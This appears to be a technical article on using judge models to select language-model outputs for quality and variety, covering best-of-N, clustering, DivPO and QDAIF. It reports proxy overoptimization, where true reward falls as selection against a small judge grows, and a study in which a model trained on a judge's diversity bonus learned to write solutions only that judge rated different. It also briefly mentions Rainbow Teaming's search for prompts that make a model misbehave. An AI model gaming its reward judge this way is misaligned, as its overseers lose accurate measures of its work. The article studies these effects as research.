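To test this, they used 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that had been fine-tuned but not trained on preferences. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the "true" scores. The judges were much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained on AlpacaRM's preferences. In some runs, they also reversed a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. In several runs, true reward rose and then fell as N grew. In others, the judge's scores matched AlpacaRM's so poorly that it was best not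 to select at all.

Soft best-of-N sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate. When Khalaf and colleagues tuned how strongly the score counted, this method reached the peak in true reward without the later fall. In a separate test on 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the judge wrong only about the 5% it scored highest. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Capping N at its best value also avoids the fall. Both methods require true scores for a sample of responses, which could come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every candidate.

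Zhang and colleagues saw no such fall up to N = 40, but the two results are compatible. Their judges were hundreds of times larger and used the grader's rubric, so the answers they ranked highest were more likely to be good by the grader's standard. A fall might still appear at a larger N, or might go undetected if the grader overrates the same answers as the judges.

### Where strict selection pays

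Strict selection makes more sense when the judge can tell the best answer from other good ones. Landesberg compared five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts, again with four answers per prompt.

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
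| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A user who wants one good answer would gain a lot from letting GPT-5.2 choose it and much less from letting Llama-3.3-70B choose. Landesberg estimates that capturing half of the possible improvement requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and capturing three quarters requires about 0.76. These thresholds apply to one dataset, whose reference scores are only a proxy for quality. All five judges are older than the strongest current models, which may rank more accurately.

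Accurate ranking doesn't preserve coverage, though, because best-of-N converges on a single answer once the pool is large, even when the ranking is perfect. Losing coverage is worthwhile only if that answer is clearly better than the alternatives. Strict selection therefore suits requests for a single answer when the usable candidates vary widely in quality, and a lenient filter suits requests for many different answers.

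The search in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* both discards weak candidates and selects the best one. Its screener discards candidates based on a prediction that is often wrong, so it works best with a lenient cutoff. The search then runs the remaining programs on real data and chooses the highest scorer, which is safe to the extent that the task's score measures what the researchers want. For stories or metaphors, the closest equivalent is to have a judge remove the clearly bad candidates and let the person who asked choose from the rest.

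## Systems that use the judge for quality and a separate rule for variety

A judge can be good at removing bad candidates and still rank the good ones by preferences that reduce variety. To limit this loss, several designs use the judge's score only to decide which candidates are good enough, or which of several similar candidates is best. A separate rule then decides which of the good candidates the system outputs.

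### Random choice and clustering

The simplest rule is to choose at random among the candidates that pass a filter. It doesn't require a definition of variety, but, like the threshold filter itself, it preserves any imbalance in how often the base model produces different good answers.

Clustering corrects some of that imbalance. The operator groups the surviving samples that give the same answer and keeps one from each group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* forms such groups with a trained classifier, on the grounds that more samples from a group add little to the first. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar way to choose training data, in which developers cluster the samples and select from each cluster. In another common method it describes, developers filter for quality first and then for diversity.

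The table uses the five-answer example again. The base shares are 20% for A, 15% each for B and C, and 10% each for D and E. The judge rejects all the unusable text and ranks the rest from A down to E. Each rule chooses one output from a pool of 16.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Different usable answers in 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 1.3 |
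| Random survivor | 29% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Random cluster | 22% | 21% | 21% | 18% | 18% | 4.5 |

Both random rules avoid the collapse, and clustering also brings the five answers closer to equal shares. An operator who wants several answers can draw a single pool and keep one answer from each cluster. Sixteen draws then give about 4.5 different answers on average, while best-of-16 produces one from the same draws.

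These figures assume perfect clustering. If the clustering method counts three wordings of A as three different answers, a large pool has seven clusters, and A gets 43% of the output, compared with 29% under random choice. If the method instead puts D and E in the same cluster, keeping one sample per cluster always drops one of them.

Clustering can also increase the share of bad text, because bad samples tend to be bad in different ways. Suppose a lenient judge passes nine good samples and nine bad ones. If the good samples form four clusters and each bad sample forms its own, keeping one sample per cluster leaves four good samples and nine bad ones, so the good share falls from 50% to 31%. A second quality check on the 13 remaining samples would help and would take less work than rechecking all 18.

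*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reverses the order by drawing many responses, selecting a small and varied subset, and only then checking whether those responses are correct. This reduces the number of checks but not the amount of sampling, so it suits tasks where experts do the checking. Selecting for variety first would be risky with a base model's pool, since fragments and failed attempts are often the most unusual candidates.

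Variety can help even a user who wants a single answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had a small instruction-tuned model solve mathematics problems by following different suggested approaches. They compared sets of 16 solutions that used one approach with sets of 16 that used four. When a reward model picked the best solution from each set, its pick was correct 67.0% of the time with one approach and 72.7% with four. Solutions in both kinds of set were equally likely to be correct on average, so the improvement came from the variety of approaches.

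### The most unusual answer above a threshold

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses, as ordinary DPO does, but chooses the pairs using a rule that favors rare answers.

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A setting called ρ defines two groups. The top group contains every response whose score is within ρ percent of the way down from the highest score to the lowest. The bottom group contains those within ρ percent of the way up from the lowest.
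3. The most unusual response in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the least unusual response in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
4. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

At ρ = 0, this is ordinary DPO with the best and worst responses. At ρ = 50%, every response is in one of the two groups.

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed five words that could be used in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 100 responses for each of 5,000 titles to build the training pairs. They defined the most unusual response as the one the model gave the lowest probability. The table shows the results on new titles, with 16 responses and therefore at most 80 different words per title.

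| Model | Different words in 16 responses | Mean reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.118 | n/a |
| Ordinary DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.165 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.158 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

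A lower threshold gave more variety and lower quality. At ρ = 30%, the trained model used 75% more distinct words than the DPO model, and its mean reward was only 6% lower. It also beat the starting model on both measures.

At ρ = 50%, the trained model still had a higher mean reward than the starting model but lost 60% of the comparisons. One likely reason is that any response without exactly five words received zero reward, which would lower the starting model's mean if it often broke that rule. The mean reward alone would make the loosest threshold look better than it was. All the quality figures come from ArmoRM, the reward model that also chose the training pairs, so they may not reflect faults that ArmoRM doesn't detect.

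Lanchantin and colleagues also had the original Llama model write one-paragraph stories with the word lists as prompts. The pattern was the same but weaker. Sets of 16 stories contained 766 different words when the lists came from the starting model, 708 when they came from the DPO model and 814 when they came from DivPO at ρ = 30%. The mean reward stayed between 0.160 and 0.164.

Another test asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The quality rule only checked that the output had the right format, so it worked as a threshold filter. The starting model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across 10,000 of its outputs, the number of different names, cities and occupations averaged 24% of the number of valid outputs. Training with DPO on fresh samples from the model as it changed lowered this figure to 9%. Training with DivPO instead, in the same setting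 and with word frequency as the measure of rarity, raised it from 24% to 54% and left the mean reward unchanged.

#### Using the rule for selection

An operator could apply the same rule to a base model's pool by outputting the least probable candidate above the threshold. With a pool of 16 in the five-answer example, this returns D or E 97% of the time and almost never returns A. Ten outputs contain 2.3 different answers on average, about half as many as with random choice. The rule is best-of-N with rarity as the score, so it replaces a preference for common answers with a preference for rare ones.

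DivPO can avoid this in training because it can remeasure rarity as the model changes. Once D becomes common, the rule stops favoring it. An operator who selects from a fixed base model can get a similar effect by choosing outputs one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen. *Data Optimization for LLMs* describes this approach for selecting examples to put in a prompt.

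The threshold also matters, because the rule for variety can only choose among answers that pass it. Both invented judges from the earlier examples give A a score of 8 and unusable text a score of 1, so ρ = 30% sets the threshold at 5.9. All five answers pass with the indulgent judge, but only A and B pass with the fussy one. Even at ρ = 50%, the fussy judge rejects D and E. The rare answers that pass may also include more of the judge's mistakes, because garbled sentences are improbable too. Lanchantin and colleagues started from an aligned model, which would produce less garbled text than a base model.

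### An archive with a place for each kind of answer

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduces QDAIF, which adapts an evolutionary search method called MAP-Elites. In QDAIF, answers compete only with others of the same kind. For short stories about a spy and a politician, it works as follows.

1. The operator chooses an axis of variety, such as horror to romance, and divides it into 20 cells. Together, the cells form the archive.
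2. A language model writes the first stories from a prompt with three handwritten examples.
3. In each later round, the system puts stories from the archive into the prompt as examples, and the model writes a new one.
4. A judge answers yes or no to whether the text is a high-quality story about a spy and a politician. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" gives the quality score.
5. The judge also says whether the story is horror or romance, and the probabilities of those two answers determine its cell.
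6. The new story enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the story already there.

QDAIF generated stories and opinion pieces with luminous-base, a 13-billion-parameter base model from Aleph Alpha. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, fine-tuned to follow instructions. This pairs a base model with an aligned judge, although the judge was not trained on human preferences and may rate writing differently from a modern chatbot.

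#### What readers thought

Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods in runs of 2,000 rounds. Their main measure, the QD score, adds up the quality of the best text in each cell. QDAIF scored significantly higher than every alternative on opinions about eating vegetables, and on stories sorted by genre, by ending or by both. However, QDAIF had searched for texts that its judge rated highly, and the same judge provided these scores.

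People also read five texts from each method on each of three tasks. The combined score in the table rises with both the quality of the texts and the number of categories readers found in the set.

| Method | Quality, 1 to 5 | Combined score from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one fixed prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Same prompt, examples shuffled | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Examples drawn from all earlier outputs | 3.30 | 0.606 |
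| Examples drawn from the 100 highest-scoring outputs | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |

The fixed-prompt method is plain selection from a base model. The model wrote 2,000 texts from one prompt, the judge sorted them into cells, and the readers saw top-scoring texts from different cells. This method matched QDAIF on the combined score and had the highest quality rating. Small differences mean little, because there were only 15 texts per method and the readers were coauthors and colleagues of the researchers. Even so, most of the benefit seems to have come from using a good prompt and keeping the best text in each cell, without the evolutionary search. The study didn't compare the selected texts with stories written by the judge itself, so it doesn't show whether they were more varied than an aligned model's.

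Choosing prompt examples by quality alone worked worse. It did not significantly beat sampling from a fixed prompt on the judge's own QD score, and it often did worse on stories sorted by genre.

#### Where the archive fails

Very high scores from the judge were unreliable. Its scores generally rose with the readers' ratings, but scores between 0.995 and 1 were unrelated to the ratings. When the search started without handwritten examples, the readers' combined score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. One text from such a run scored 0.997 although it only named a John le Carré novel and declared one man its spy and another its politician, with no plot. On the opinion task, the quality question covered only whether the text was on topic, so a text that made the same complaint about the taste of vegetables three times scored 0.99.

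The archive also preserves only the kinds of variety that the operator names. Within a cell, the judge's ranking alone decides which text is kept. If 2,000 texts spread evenly over 20 cells, each winner is the best of about 100. In the five-answer example, if A, B and C belong in one cell and D and E in another, a large enough pool leaves only A and D. A writer might also care about a trait that has no axis, such as whether the story is in the first person. When Bradley and colleagues used an axis for whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected the interaction between the two.

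Requiring variety along chosen axes sometimes increases variety in other ways too. In one test, GPT-4 wrote sorting programs for an archive with axes for efficiency and difficulty, neither of which mentioned the choice of algorithm. Only 47% of the programs used bubble sort, a simple and slow method, compared with 95% when GPT-4 received the problem directly.

GPT-4 also both wrote and judged poems in a task with 25 cells for combinations of genre and tone. QDAIF reached a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for repeatedly asking for an excellent poem, but some cells, including ones for limericks, stayed empty. Naming a genre and tone in the rewriting prompt helped fill them. That version did only about as well as asking GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone, so an operator who can list the kinds of answer they want may not need an archive.

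#### Later systems

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The judge compares candidates instead of scoring them, and the system rejects near-copies of the text it started from. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) used four different language models to produce the variations. In a game where short programs fight inside a simulated computer, the mixed group achieved a higher quality-diversity (QD) score and filled more cells than groups of copies of one model with the same budget.

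*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) replaced the judge's axes with fixed measures, which for creative writing are sentence embeddings, sentiment, formality and readability. Its system filled 46% more cells than QDAIF and had a 41% higher QD score. Unlike QDAIF, it also produces variations by adjusting numerical prompts, so the fixed measures may not explain the gain.

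The design doesn't transfer easily to every medium. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) describes an attempt to use QDAIF for images, with models that can interpret images as the judges. The judges' feedback on quality and on the axes was not consistent or detailed enough to guide the search, and choosing suitable axes was an extra burden on the user.

### When the judge also decides what counts as different

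A separate rule for variety helps less if the same kind of model defines both quality and variety. If the model classifies two unusual answers as equivalent, the system will discard one of them, and if it classifies rewordings as new answers, the output will be repetitive.

Judges can be fairly accurate at sorting texts into broad categories. In the QDAIF study, the judge put a text in the same category as a human reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed and neither called the text neutral, the judge matched them 95% of the time. But the categories were simple, such as horror and romance, and most differences between good answers are subtler.

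Lanchantin and colleagues tested a judge of variety within DivPO, using Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct instead of the probability rule to pick the most and least unusual responses. Among the settings that still won at least half of their comparisons with the starting model, the judge raised the number of different words by at most 2%, compared with up to 16% for word frequency and up to 35% for model probability. Counting different words directly favors the word-frequency rule, but not the probability rule, which did best.

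In *QD-Rec* (2026), a system that evolves recommendations, a language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbors in the archive and decides whether it is new enough to admit. The archive kept growing, but its measured variety, the average distance in meaning between entries, barely changed after about 100 evaluations. The paper attributes this to new entries being distinct ideas within a region that the archive already covered. Those entries may add useful variety, or the judge may have been admitting ideas that a user would consider much the same.

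#### Training on a judge's diversity score

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of training a model to satisfy a judge of diversity. They counted two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different only if they differed in mathematical tools, problem setup or perspective. GPT-5.2's judgments matched human labels on 85% of 80 solution pairs. With simpler prompts, it had counted solutions as different when they differed only in notation or formatting.

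They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, with reinforcement learning. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Each correct solution received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of solutions in its group, so rarer approaches received larger bonuses. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, served as an independent check. The table gives the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions.

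| Model | Training judge (Qwen) | Independent judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained for correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Trained with the diversity bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Diversity fell during training despite the bonus, by 18% according to Qwen, the training judge, and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, the independent judge. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training but fewer afterwards. By its count, the bonus left the model with fewer approaches than training for correctness alone. Two other formulas for the bonus gave similar results.

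Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge rated as different. They tested one model size on one kind of task, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. Selecting from a fixed base model should reduce the problem, because the base model can't adapt to the judge. But if an operator searches a large pool for the set of answers with the highest judged variety, that set will tend to contain pairs that the judge wrongly rates as different. Retraining on the selected samples could then teach the model those mistakes.

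Measures that don't involve a judge also have weaknesses. In the same study, rewording a solution often changed its word overlap and embedding more than switching to another approach did. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with a bonus for differences in wording, 81% of the later gain in that measure came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach. When Bradley and colleagues used embeddings to measure both quality and variety on the opinion task, the readers' combined score fell from 0.617 to 0.308. The highest-scoring texts had become very similar to the phrase that defined the topic.

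If one model clusters the answers that pass the filter, a different model or a person can check a sample of the clusters for equivalent answers that were separated and different answers that were merged.
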